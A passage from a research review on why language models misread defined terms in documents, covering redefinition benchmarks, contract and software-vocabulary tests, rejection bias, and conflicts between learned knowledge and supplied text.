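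They also asked a model whether each term had a special use. For the Reddit terms it classed as narrower or shifted in meaning, the source entry corrected 29 per cent of answers on average, compared with 27 per cent for terms it classed as having no special use. A model may therefore be able to identify words that a community uses differently, but this hardly predicts which questions it will get wrong.

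### Wrong answers that repeat

To see whether repeating a question helps to check an answer, Wu and Xiao looked at ten more answers to each of the 229 synthetic questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash got wrong without a definition. The first answer to each question used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, while the other ten allowed some randomness.

| Type of word | First answers that were wrong | Same wrong answer in all ten samples | Still wrong after a majority vote |
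|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 168 of 461 | 74 (44%) | 110 (65%) |
| Invented word | 40 of 158 | 12 (30%) | 23 (58%) |
| Common word in its usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 7 (33%) | 9 (43%) |
| All | 229 of 761 | 93 (41%) | 142 (62%) |

The 93 answers in the middle column are stable errors. A user who asked eleven times would have got the same wrong answer each time, and might reasonably have taken the consistency as a sign that the answer was right. Majority voting, which takes the most common of the ten answers, fixed only 38 per cent of the original errors. It did worst on the redefined words, which also had the most errors.

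Oddly, on another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten samples gave the right answer. If greedy decoding had picked the likeliest of the four options when it gave a wrong answer, the right option could have had a probability of at most one half, and the chance of ten right answers in a row would have been less than one in a thousand. Something other than randomness must have differed between the first answer and the later ones, perhaps the prompt or some text that the model wrote before choosing, but the paper doesn't explain it. Whatever the explanation, the 93 stable errors were wrong under both procedures, but voting might have fixed even fewer errors if the two procedures had matched.

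### Confidence that gives no warning

Low stated confidence was no better a warning signal than disagreement between repeated answers. Wu and Xiao tested these two main signals on the 456 shared questions, with ten samples from DeepSeek V4 Flash used to measure disagreement. Each signal had an AUROC of about 0.62 across all the questions, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. On the redefined common words, disagreement scored 0.56 and stated confidence 0.46.

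The score for stated confidence has an uncertainty range of 0.38 to 0.55, so it is best read as showing that stated confidence gives no information about whether the model is wrong, not that the model is more confident when it is wrong. Stated confidence scored 0.72 for invented words, where it fell somewhat when the model made a mistake. It showed no such drop when the mistake involved a familiar word used in an unfamiliar sense.

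This makes sense if the passage reads well under the usual meaning. The reporting clause about trademarks contains no contradiction that might lower a model's confidence.

The pattern also appeared in Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score for each answer. Without definitions, the score ranked Jev's errors with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.66 on the synthetic, Reddit and contract questions. With a drafted gloss, the AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.87. The gloss also cut the error rate on the synthetic questions from 42 to 5 per cent, so the two sets of AUROC figures describe different mistakes, and those that remained may have been easier to detect. Still, the score worked less well when Jev lacked the definitions, which is awkward because one would want it to reveal that they were missing.

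### What definitions repair in real contracts

The improvement was much smaller on the main set of contract questions. GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 wrong without the definitions. Adding the contract's definitions corrected 163 of these errors and left the other 157, but it also made 83 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent.

These rates depend on how Wu and Xiao chose the questions. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate the difficulty of all 6,529 contract questions:

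risk = 1 − (probability that the small model gives to the right answer, without the definition)

They then sorted the questions into five risk bands and took 300 from each. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate was 1.0 per cent in the lowest band and 52.3 per cent in the highest. The full set has far more easy questions than hard ones, so the sample overstates the overall error rate. Wu and Xiao estimate that the model would get 13.2 per cent of all 6,529 questions wrong.

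On the synthetic questions, the risk score separated the larger models' errors from their correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.85 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.81 for GPT-6 Astra. Unlike stated confidence, it can't be calculated without the correct answer, so it can help someone choose test questions but can't be used to warn a user about a likely error. It worked just as well on words used in their usual sense, so it measures how difficult a question is and doesn't isolate the effect of a missing definition.

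The 157 remaining errors probably have several causes. A contract's definition may refer to another clause or an exhibit that the model hasn't received. In one case, the exhibit needed to answer the question had been blacked out of the contract. Wu and Xiao had a model sort the errors by likely cause. It attributed 53 to a term's usual meaning overriding the definition provided, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing links to other parts of the contract and 15 to inadequate definitions. One had another cause and 14 got no label. The 53 are this study's closest examples of a model misreading a definition it was given, but Wu and Xiao warn that the labels may not reflect the real causes.

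The 83 broken answers deserve as much attention, because people tend to assume more context can only help. A definition can mislead if the model applies it too widely or if the question depends on something else in the contract.

On a separate set of 671 contract questions, accuracy rose from 77 per cent to 98 per cent with the contract's own wording, and to 90 per cent with a model's paraphrase of it. Wu and Xiao built these questions around the definitions, whereas they built the larger set from places where a contract uses a term. That probably explains most of the difference between the two sets. A definition settles what falls under a term, but a question about what a party must do under a particular clause may also need other parts of the contract. The lower accuracy with the paraphrase suggests that paraphrasing can lose details that matter.

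### Following a definition that is in the prompt

Redefinition tasks test more directly whether a model can use a definition it has been given. The prompt gives a familiar word or symbol a new meaning, followed by an easy question about it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known set, which came from a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one item, the model is told to redefine π as 462, then choose 4 or 3 as its first digit. People agreed with the answer key on every item that the organisers had them check.

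In every model family the organisers tested on this task, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the families it scored no better than chance. The organisers suggested that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and so give less weight to the prompt. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already found that performance recovered in still larger models on six of the contest's eleven winning tasks, and that a single worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline on all eleven.

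The task is now easy for the best models. When Wu and Xiao ran its 1,244 items in 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the new meaning on 95.0 per cent and GPT-6 Astra on 99.8 per cent. When the redefinition was removed, both used the usual meaning about 98 per cent of the time. An inability to follow definitions is therefore very unlikely to explain why GPT-6 Astra misses 36.5 per cent of questions about redefined words.

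DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 63.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The same version scored 93 per cent on Reddit terms when given the community's own glossary entry, so it can use a supplied definition. Perhaps it follows believable definitions, such as an entry explaining that gamers call a certain player a tank, but resists plainly arbitrary ones, such as setting π to 462. GPT-4 showed similar resistance when Mohammadi and colleagues gave it wrong definitions from logic.

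Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, made the task harder. They gave new values to 15 constants and to common units of measurement, and tested 19 models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the new values were close to the real ones (π as 4.5) and others were absurd (π as −10). Other redefinitions gave one constant the value of another, such as setting π to the Planck constant, a tiny number from quantum physics. The questions ranged from the first digit of π, through π multiplied by 3, to the surface area of the Earth. The researchers called an answer "anchored" if it was wrong under the new definition but would have been right under the original one.

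The table shows how many of the 15 answers were anchored for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3, on the hardest questions and the most extreme replacements of one constant with another.

| Model | Right answers with no redefinition | Anchored, free answer | Anchored, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 8 | 14 |

Larger models were more likely to keep the usual value here. Part of the increase is expected, because a model can only fall back on a value it knows. Each figure also comes from just 15 constants, so a difference of two or three answers means little. But when π and the other constants were given negative or otherwise unrealistic values and the question asked only for the first digit, Llama 405B never based its answer on the usual value. It could follow the redefinition when the question named the constant.

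The question about the Earth doesn't mention π, so a model has to recall the formula, notice that it contains a redefined constant, and use the new value. This is closer to working with a document, where a clause may depend on a definition without repeating it. But the example is also unfair, since the Earth doesn't change size when someone redefines a symbol. Most people would accept the real surface area as correct, even though it would be wrong by the researchers' answer key.

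Stringli and colleagues also report that "false confidence" rises with model size, based on how often models refused to answer. On free-form questions without examples in the prompt, refusals made up 56 per cent of Llama 8B's wrong answers, compared with 1 per cent of Llama 405B's. The researchers didn't ask the models how confident they were, and a model that refuses less may just be more willing to go along with the question. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning reduced its anchored answers only slightly.

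Newer evidence suggests that larger models do not always favour usual meanings more than smaller ones do. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models new English meanings for 150 familiar Mandarin nouns, redefining the word for "programmer" as "apple", for example, and had them translate sentences containing the nouns. The translations used the new meaning 75 per cent of the time. In all four families with a smaller and a larger model, the larger one used it more often. One pair was Llama 3 8B and 70B, two of the models that showed the opposite trend with physical constants. The trends may differ because translating a word defined in the prompt takes one step, while the physics questions took several.

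Seven of the nine models also used the new meanings in most translations even when the prompt told them to ignore any newly created rule. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the overall rate from 75 to 57 per cent. A model can therefore err by keeping a usual meaning that the document has replaced or by adopting a definition that doesn't apply. The second kind of error may account for some of the 83 contract answers that became wrong when definitions were added.

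A document can also weaken its own definition by using words loosely later on. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, was told to treat one word as if it were another. Told that "letter" meant "mouse", the model gave "letter" a 59 per cent probability of completing a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse between the instruction and the sentence to be completed made "mouse" the more likely word again. Without the redefinition, the added sentence had almost no effect. The experiment covered 870 pairs of words but only one model, and defined terms are used more carefully in contracts than in most documents.

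### Doubtful answer keys and ordinary use

The error rates in Wu and Xiao's four sets depend on answer keys that a model drafted. To check the keys, Wu and Xiao had two other models review 20 questions from each set alongside the source. Both models supported the stored answer for 18 of the synthetic questions and 13 of the contract questions, but for only 5 of the exchange questions and 3 of the Reddit questions.

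One of the two authors then answered 27 of these 80 questions without seeing the keys and later compared the results with the sources. This author found 10 keys supported, 14 questions invalid or insufficiently supported, and 3 borderline. One question listed only the letters A to D as its options, and another treated an action as compulsory when the contract only allowed it. Six of the nine contract questions in the review were defective.

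The review deliberately included 17 questions on which the two models had disagreed, so it was bound to find more faults than a random sample would, and we can't conclude that half of all the questions are bad. Wu and Xiao's results barely changed when they removed the 14 defective questions, but this isn't very reassuring, because those are a tiny fraction of the total and most of the other answer keys remain unchecked. The synthetic results are the most trustworthy, since nearly all the sampled answer keys were correct and a definition brought the models' errors close to zero. The figure of 157 unrepaired contract errors is much less certain.

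These tests also can't be used to estimate how often the problem arises in ordinary use, because Wu and Xiao wrote them to probe the limits of defined terms. They also added definitions to two established contract tests. When models had to find particular clauses, the score changed by at most 0.3 points out of 100. When models had to judge whether a contract supports a given statement, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points. A reader can usually find the insurance clause without the definition of "Term", but needs it to work out when the cover may lapse. Nobody has counted how many people ask questions that depend on a definition in this way.

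## A software engineering standard: do models know the definitions at all?

Nobody graded the definitions that models wrote for Wu and Xiao. Mancoridis and colleagues graded theirs and found 94.2 per cent correct, but a model that can write a good definition may not recognise one. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested recognition by showing six models software engineering definitions and asking whether each was correct. They didn't ask the models to write definitions or summarise documents, so their results concern only what models know about terms when they have no document to consult.

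### Definitions with a phrase cut or a word swapped

The definitions come from ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a vocabulary of more than 4,600 entries that three standards bodies publish to standardize how engineers use terms. Ejaz and colleagues took 4,618 definitions and made a false version of each by either cutting a qualifying phrase or swapping a key word for a similar one. They chose the replacement words with GloVe, an older technique for measuring how similarly words are used.

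The table shows part of one definition for each method. The cut example is from the study, and the swap example is invented, using a definition from the vocabulary.

| Method | Term | Original wording | False version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase cut | Conversational | "interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialog" | "interaction resembles a human dialog" |
| Word swapped | Wearout-failure period | "hardware failures occur at an increasing rate due to deterioration" | "software failures occur at an increasing rate due to deterioration" |

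The swap produces a false statement, since software doesn't wear out the way hardware does. The cut only makes the definition too broad, because two computers exchanging messages might now count as conversational.

Ejaz and colleagues asked the model whether the technical definition was correct and told it to answer True or False and explain its reasoning. Models had more trouble recognising correct definitions than false ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

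### Why one rate isn't enough

The models accepted between 16.3 and 74.6 per cent of the correct definitions and rejected between 63.0 and 96.2 per cent of the false ones. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's counts. Half the definitions were false, so a model that made no mistakes would have called 50 per cent of them incorrect.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted (%) | False definitions rejected (%) | Average of the two (%) | All definitions called incorrect (%) |
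|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6 | 63.0 | 69 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 94.4 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2 | 96.1 | 65 | 81 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 89.6 | 61 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 92.1 | 57 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3 | 96.2 | 56 | 90 |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored highest on the false definitions, but it also rejected 83.7 per cent of the correct ones. Ejaz and colleagues call this tendency to answer False a rejection bias. Testing only false definitions would have hidden it, since a program that answered False every time would have had a perfect score.

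Averaging the two rates can still hide such a bias, because a very high rate makes up for a very low one. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests models on yes-or-no questions in logic, therefore scores each model by the lower of its two accuracies, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0. Opus scores 63.0 here by that rule, Gemini 37.8 and GPT-5.2 without reasoning 16.3.

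The bias also affects how much a user can learn from each answer. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 8,305 definitions, of which 4,442 (53 per cent) were false. Half of the definitions in the whole set were false, so its rejections carried almost no information. Its acceptances were more useful, as 755 of the 931 definitions it accepted (81 per cent) were correct. If an engineer asked this model to check a glossary with 95 correct definitions and 5 false ones, at the same rates it would reject about 80 of the correct definitions and nearly all the false ones.

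All six models have since been superseded, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on their successors.

### A preference for "no"

A model may reject a definition because it misunderstands the term or because it leans towards negative answers whatever the subject. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, using wordings such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree". In English, the models leaned towards "no" whatever it meant in each wording. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged texts to be positive rather than negative 39.9 per cent of the time on a continuous scale but only 24.6 per cent when they had to choose between two answers.

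*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests asking the same question in yes-or-no and multiple-choice form to tell a preference for the negative word from a real judgement. If negative answers are more common in the yes-or-no form, the format is partly responsible. Ejaz and colleagues used a single prompt, so they can't separate the two causes. They could have shown the original and false versions side by side and asked which was correct, since a habit of answering False wouldn't help or hurt a model there.

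Models have a similar bias when they review software. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that they often judge that correct code fails its requirements. According to *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), asking a model to explain and fix code makes it more likely to assume that the code has defects. Ejaz and colleagues also asked for an explanation, but not a correction, and didn't test whether the answers would change if they didn't ask for one.

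For each model, Ejaz and colleagues read 50 explanations of wrongly rejected definitions. In between 86 and 98 per cent of these, five of the six models misread the definition or found a fault that wasn't there, such as the absence of a qualifier that the term doesn't need. The researchers take this as evidence that the models lack understanding. However, they had prompted the models to give the verdict before the explanation. A model without a separate reasoning stage that follows this order has already written "False" when it begins to explain, and may invent a fault to justify the answer.

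By contrast, in 62 per cent of the wrong rejections by GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the criticism was coherent and accurate but applied a stricter standard than the vocabulary's. If those cases counted as correct, the model's acceptance rate would rise from 33 to about 75 per cent, level with Opus.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 differed

Opus was the only model to accept most of the correct definitions, and the only one to call fewer than half of all definitions incorrect (44 per cent). Ejaz and colleagues say it seems to have an acceptance bias instead. That bias is slight compared with the other models' bias towards rejection. The direction of the bias also depended on the model in the logic benchmark, with some leaning strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

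Most of the false definitions that Opus accepted had a phrase missing. It rejected 83.2 per cent of the definitions with a swapped word but only 48.4 per cent of those with a missing phrase, while the other models rejected at least 87 per cent of both. In 62 per cent of the wrong acceptances sampled, Opus identified the problem in its explanation but excused it. It may have failed to act on what it found, or it may have reasonably accepted a slightly incomplete definition, since the prompt didn't specify how complete a definition had to be.

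Opus has the best average in the table, but the ranking depends on the measure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer, has a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of correct definitions accepted) − z(share of false definitions accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Gemini and GPT-5.2 with reasoning both score about 1.3, compared with 1.0 for Opus and 0.8 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. By this measure, some of the models that rejected most of the correct definitions were slightly better than Opus at telling them from the false ones. A model can have both a rejection bias and some ability to discriminate, although the study's abstract contrasts the bias with "genuine discriminative understanding".

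### The phrase that the model put back

The vocabulary defines standby redundancy as the use of redundant elements that remain inoperative "until a failure occurs in a primary element". The false version ends at "until a failure occurs", which leaves out which element has to fail.

GPT-5.2 with reasoning labeled the shortened definition correct, but its explanation described a standby element that comes into use when the *primary* element fails. The model had filled in the missing condition from prior knowledge, then evaluated the definition as if it included that condition. Opus also accepted the shortened definition.

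Opus did much the same with demand paging, a method of managing a computer's memory. In the original definition, pages of data move from auxiliary storage to main storage only when the computer needs them. Ejaz and colleagues cut "to main storage", so their version omitted where the pages go. Opus accepted this version while explaining that the pages go "into main memory only when they are referenced".

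The models knew the definitions in these examples, and that knowledge seems to have kept them from noticing the gap. Ejaz and colleagues found 78 false definitions that both reasoning models accepted but at least one model without reasoning rejected. The researchers suggest that models without reasoning read the text more literally. That is possible, but those models rejected most definitions anyway, so they were bound to catch some gaps by chance.

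It is also unclear when the models restored the missing words. The researchers worked from the explanation each model gave with its answer, because companies usually hide or only summarise the reasoning a model writes before answering. The explanations show that GPT-5.2 and Opus had the missing information, but they don't show that restoring it caused the models to accept the definition.

Knowledgeable human readers also fill gaps, usually without harm. An engineer who reads "until a failure occurs" will assume that the primary part fails. But when someone asks what a document says, the same habit can produce a misdescription. Suppose a power station's manual says that the backup pump starts "when a failure occurs", and an inspector asks a chat model which failure starts it. The model may answer that the backup starts when the main pump fails. The pump may work that way, and the manual should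 say so, but it doesn't specify which failure. The inspector would miss an omission that might matter in an emergency.

The error would be hard to spot because the model's answer is sensible and agrees with a correct definition of standby redundancy. The answer might even be true and still be a faithfulness error. The harm would be greater if the station had deliberately wired the backup to start after *any* failure, since the model would have replaced an unusual rule with the usual one.

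Ejaz and colleagues didn't test models on manuals or other long documents, and the habit is only one possible explanation for a bad summary. The biologist's summary, for example, went beyond filling a gap by replacing the paper's subject with a different field.

Missing phrases were harder to detect than swapped words for every model. All six accepted the same 69 false definitions, and 62 of these had a phrase missing. A swapped word looks out of place in the text, but to notice a missing phrase, a model has to compare the text with a complete definition that it isn't given.

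### What counted as correct

The prompt template has one slot, marked for the definition, and no separate slot for the term. The template doesn't show whether the definition slot also held the term. If it didn't, the models had to guess which term was being defined, and many of their rejections would be much less surprising. It is hard to judge whether "interaction resembles a human dialog" is part of a correct definition without knowing that the term is "conversational".

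The template also doesn't mention the standard. The researchers counted a definition as correct if it had the vocabulary's wording, but a model could reasonably take the question to be whether the definition was acceptable in general. The two can differ, as they do for "hyperparameter", one of the study's examples. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a report on testing AI systems, defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and marks the definition as specific to neural networks. Stanford HAI's *What is a Hyperparameter?* applies the term to machine learning models in general, so a chat model could justifiably reject the ISO/IEC definition as too narrow.

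The 2017 printed vocabulary has no entry for "hyperparameter", so the researchers probably took at least some definitions from a later source, such as the online database behind the printed edition.

The vocabulary isn't a perfect answer key either. Its entry for "operable" reads only "state of", evidently because the rest is missing. If that entry was among the 4,618, the right response was to reject it. Many other entries only spell out an abbreviation, such as "hardware" for HW.

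The researchers made some definitions false by cutting phrases from them, but a similar cut wouldn't work for "standard". The vocabulary gives two meanings for the term, and the second is practically the first without the phrase "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", so cutting that phrase from the first would leave a correct definition. ISO/IEC/IEEE list several meanings for many terms, including nine for "implementation", so other cuts may sometimes turn one legitimate meaning into another.

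These problems probably explain only some of the rejections. Ejaz and colleagues found no sign that the models preferred definitions from other standards, and most of the explanations they read for wrong rejections contained real mistakes.

### No human scores for comparison

Ejaz and colleagues conclude that models don't understand software engineering terms at an expert level, but they didn't test any experts. They admit that people would also find it hard to notice a cut like the one in "conversational". Software engineers might reject a fair number of the official definitions too, especially if they had to guess the terms.

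The study can still compare models, because they all judged the same definitions. GPT-5.2 accepted twice as many correct definitions with reasoning as without it, and Opus accepted more than four times as many as GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Poor wording in the vocabulary can't explain differences that large. But without human scores, nobody can say whether an engineer would do better or worse than Opus's 74.6 per cent.

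## Why a model can misread a text whose terms it can define

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model that knows a term still misdescribes a document that uses it. The model may rely on what it learned in training over the text, or the passage it needs may be missing. The same model may also answer differently when a question is reworded. It may fill gaps with what usually appears there, and its training may have taught it to answer confidently when it should express uncertainty. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same bad summary.

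### Learned meanings outweigh the text

Suppose a model has written that the biologist's paper proposes "a method for aligning". The model's training may strongly favour "AI systems" as the next words, while the paper favours "sequences". If the paper's influence is too weak to overcome the learned preference, the model writes "AI systems", and the rest of the summary tends to repeat the mistake. If this explanation is right, models should misread texts most often when what they have learned competes with the text, and strengthening the text's influence should reduce these errors.

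Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested the first of these predictions by editing passages. In one, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a sentence about the American declaration of war in 1917. When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

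memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

When the passage was edited, a model trained on a general set of questions kept the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time, and one trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75 per cent of the time. These rates rose with model size. A drop in confidence was only a weak sign that a model had kept the original answer. When the general model did so on a question from its training set, it was less confident than with the unedited passage in 63 per cent of cases, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

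These models had been trained on the same kind of question, and sometimes on the same questions. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that some memorisation (2 to 15 per cent) remained even after the researchers altered every supporting document, and traced it almost entirely to training on such questions. The early results may therefore reflect remembered training answers more than the general knowledge a model would apply to a new paper.

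Newer experiments change a model's internal activity directly. In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B passages containing false facts. The model gave the passage's answer 35.3 per cent of the time and the answer it had learned 32.3 per cent. The researchers then compared its internal activity with and without a passage, averaged the difference over about 1,500 questions, and added twice that average to the model's activity while it was answering. This raised the share of passage answers to 70.9 per cent and cut the share of learned answers to 9.3 per cent.

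However, rewording the prompt raised the first figure to 70.4 per cent with no intervention. Much of the apparent failure to read may have been uncertainty about whether the user wanted the passage's answer or the true one. In one of the counted failures, the passage credited John Williams with the score of *Titanic*, and Llama replied that James Horner had composed it, "not John Williams, as mentioned in the context". Llama had read the passage correctly and openly disagreed with it, which is quite different from describing a biology paper as a paper on AI safety without flagging any disagreement.

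Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, count the opposite behaviour as the error because they study models that believe false documents. Their basic prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed when the two conflicted. GPT-5.1 adopted a false claim on 42.7 per cent of questions about events from before its training data ended, and on 92.0 per cent of questions about later events. We would expect this difference if learned knowledge competes with a text only when the model has knowledge of the subject, though the two sets of events may also differ in other ways. GPT-4.1-mini adopted 82.1 per cent of the false claims even for the earlier events, so learned knowledge doesn't always override the text.

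The instructions mattered as much as the dates. A second prompt told models to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline. With this prompt, the rate at which o4-mini adopted false claims about the earlier events rose from 33.9 to 87.0 per cent. Telling a model to "check the document carefully" may therefore also lead it to rely on the document over what it learned in training.

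How firmly a text states something also affects whether a model follows it, at least for small open models. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found that Qwen2.5-7B followed false claims about colours 90 per cent of the time when the prompt presented them as certain ("The grass is definitely purple"), but 14 per cent when it presented them as rumours. They then took the part of the model's internal activity that tracked this difference and swapped it between matching prompts. The swap reproduced between 30 and 68 per cent of the shift in three families of models, which is good evidence that this activity helps to cause the choice. A contract's definition is about as firm as text gets, but a biology paper seldom states its field, so a model has to work it out from weaker clues.

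### Giving the text more weight

If learned meanings are the problem, one remedy is to amplify whatever the document contributes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, do this with context-aware decoding. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, with the document and without it. Both calculations include the request and the answer so far. The method then favours tokens that the document made more likely:

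score = p(token with document) × [p(token with document) / p(token without document)]^α

The software rescales the scores to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and 0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tasks where the text conflicts with what the model learned in training. This invented example for the biology paper uses α = 1 and treats each row as a single token.

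| Next word | Without the paper | With the paper | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.31 | 0.16 |
| sequences | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 1.60 | 0.80 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.05 |

With ordinary decoding, "AI systems" is still the most likely continuation after the model reads the paper. The adjustment makes "sequences" clearly the most likely, because reading the paper quadrupled its probability.

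On passages with substituted answers, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent, but the largest FLAN-T5 model's only from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent. FLAN-T5 was trained to follow instructions, as today's chat models are, so chat models may gain less from the method than LLaMA did. FLAN-T5's training also included the original versions of these questions, so instruction training may not be the only reason for its smaller gain. A related method from Anand and colleagues, which intervenes only when it detects a conflict, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 35.3 to just 35.5 per cent.

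Wu and Xiao had Qwen2.5-14B answer 1,200 questions about contracts from retrieved passages, and context-aware decoding lowered its accuracy from 74.7 to 71.9 per cent, a loss of 2.8 points (95 per cent interval 1.0 to 4.4). One possible reason is that the formula penalises useful knowledge along with misleading knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 without a passage, and a slightly confusing passage lowers it to 0.80. With α = 1 and a single wrong alternative, the formula lowers it further, to 0.64.

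Context-aware decoding also can't amplify a definition that is missing from the passage. When Wu and Xiao added definitions to the passages, ordinary decoding scored 81.8 per cent and context-aware decoding 81.6, which is no real difference. If Qwen had often been following its learned meanings instead of the definitions in the passages, amplifying the text should have helped. This is evidence against the first explanation for contracts, although it comes from one model and one way of amplifying the text.

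### The decisive passage is missing or overlooked

In that experiment, adding the definitions raised the score under ordinary decoding by 7.1 points, which suggests that missing text was a larger problem than a failure to weigh it properly.

A search of a long file looks for passages that resemble the question. For the question about how long the insurance must last, it will probably find the insurance clause but may miss the page that defines "Term", because that page need not mention insurance. This explanation is easy to test, because if it is right, pasting the missing passage beside the question should correct the answer.

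Supplying definitions often helps a model interpret contracts. Wu and Xiao chose the definitions in the decoding experiment partly by using a score that depended on the answer key, which may have inflated the 7.1-point gain. But when they added every available definition whose term they detected, without that selection, accuracy still rose from 82.1 to 88.2 per cent.

A model can also overlook a passage that is in its context window. Components called attention heads control how much a language model draws on each earlier token as it writes. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) identified a group of heads that largely control this in long inputs. Models became distracted by irrelevant text when these heads gave too little attention to the relevant part, and increasing that attention reduced the problem. A model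 could therefore miss a definition on page 2 of a long manual even though it received the whole file.

A passage's position may also matter. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that they favoured the earlier evidence when several passages in a prompt contradicted one another. Such a model could misread a contract that defines a term at the start and amends it in an appendix. But in the small experiment with "letter" and "mouse", an ordinary sentence placed after a redefinition was enough to undo it, so models don't always favour the earlier text.

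When a model misreads a paper of ordinary length, I would suspect an incomplete upload or search before I suspected that the model had overlooked text it was given. Newer models have mostly stopped losing material in the middle of long inputs. Overlooked text is also a poor explanation for errors on prompts of a few lines, such as one that redefines π directly above the question.

### Different questions draw different answers

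A model may define a term correctly but misdescribe it in a summary because it learned the two tasks from different kinds of text. Encyclopedias and textbooks contain many sentences that begin "sequence alignment is", so a request for a definition closely resembles text that is common in the model's training data. A request to classify a new example resembles other kinds of text, so the model may handle one request well and the other badly. If this explanation is right, models should contradict themselves even when no document is involved, and their answers should change with the wording of the question.

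In 2023, chat models could answer a question correctly and then reject the same answer when asked to judge it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example: ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The researchers had models produce an answer and then judge it in a separate query. To stop a model from passing by approving everything, they either requested a wrong answer as well as a right one or shuffled the options. GPT-4's answers and judgments agreed 76 per cent of the time on average.

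That average covers a range from 52 per cent on a task about writing in character, where guessing gives 50, to 95 per cent on factual questions. Factual questions are the closest to definitions, so the inconsistency was smallest on the task most relevant here. When Li and colleagues trained an open model, Alpaca-30B, only on those of its answers that agreed with its own judgements, its consistency rose from 60 to 93 per cent. The later reasoning model o3-mini hardly ever rejected its own examples of a concept, which also suggests that this kind of contradiction isn't inevitable.

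#### From the term to the description and back

The reversal curse is a more specific version of the same idea. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training had made the name likely after the description, but not the reverse.

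"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time, although its training to protect privacy may have lowered that figure.

The reversal curse can explain only a few misreadings of supplied text, because it applies to facts a model has to recall. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. The curse could still matter when a paper describes a procedure without naming it, because the model then has to get from a description to a term, while a definition question goes from a term to a description. A model could therefore define sequence alignment and fail to recognise it in such a paper, though the biologist's paper would almost certainly name it.

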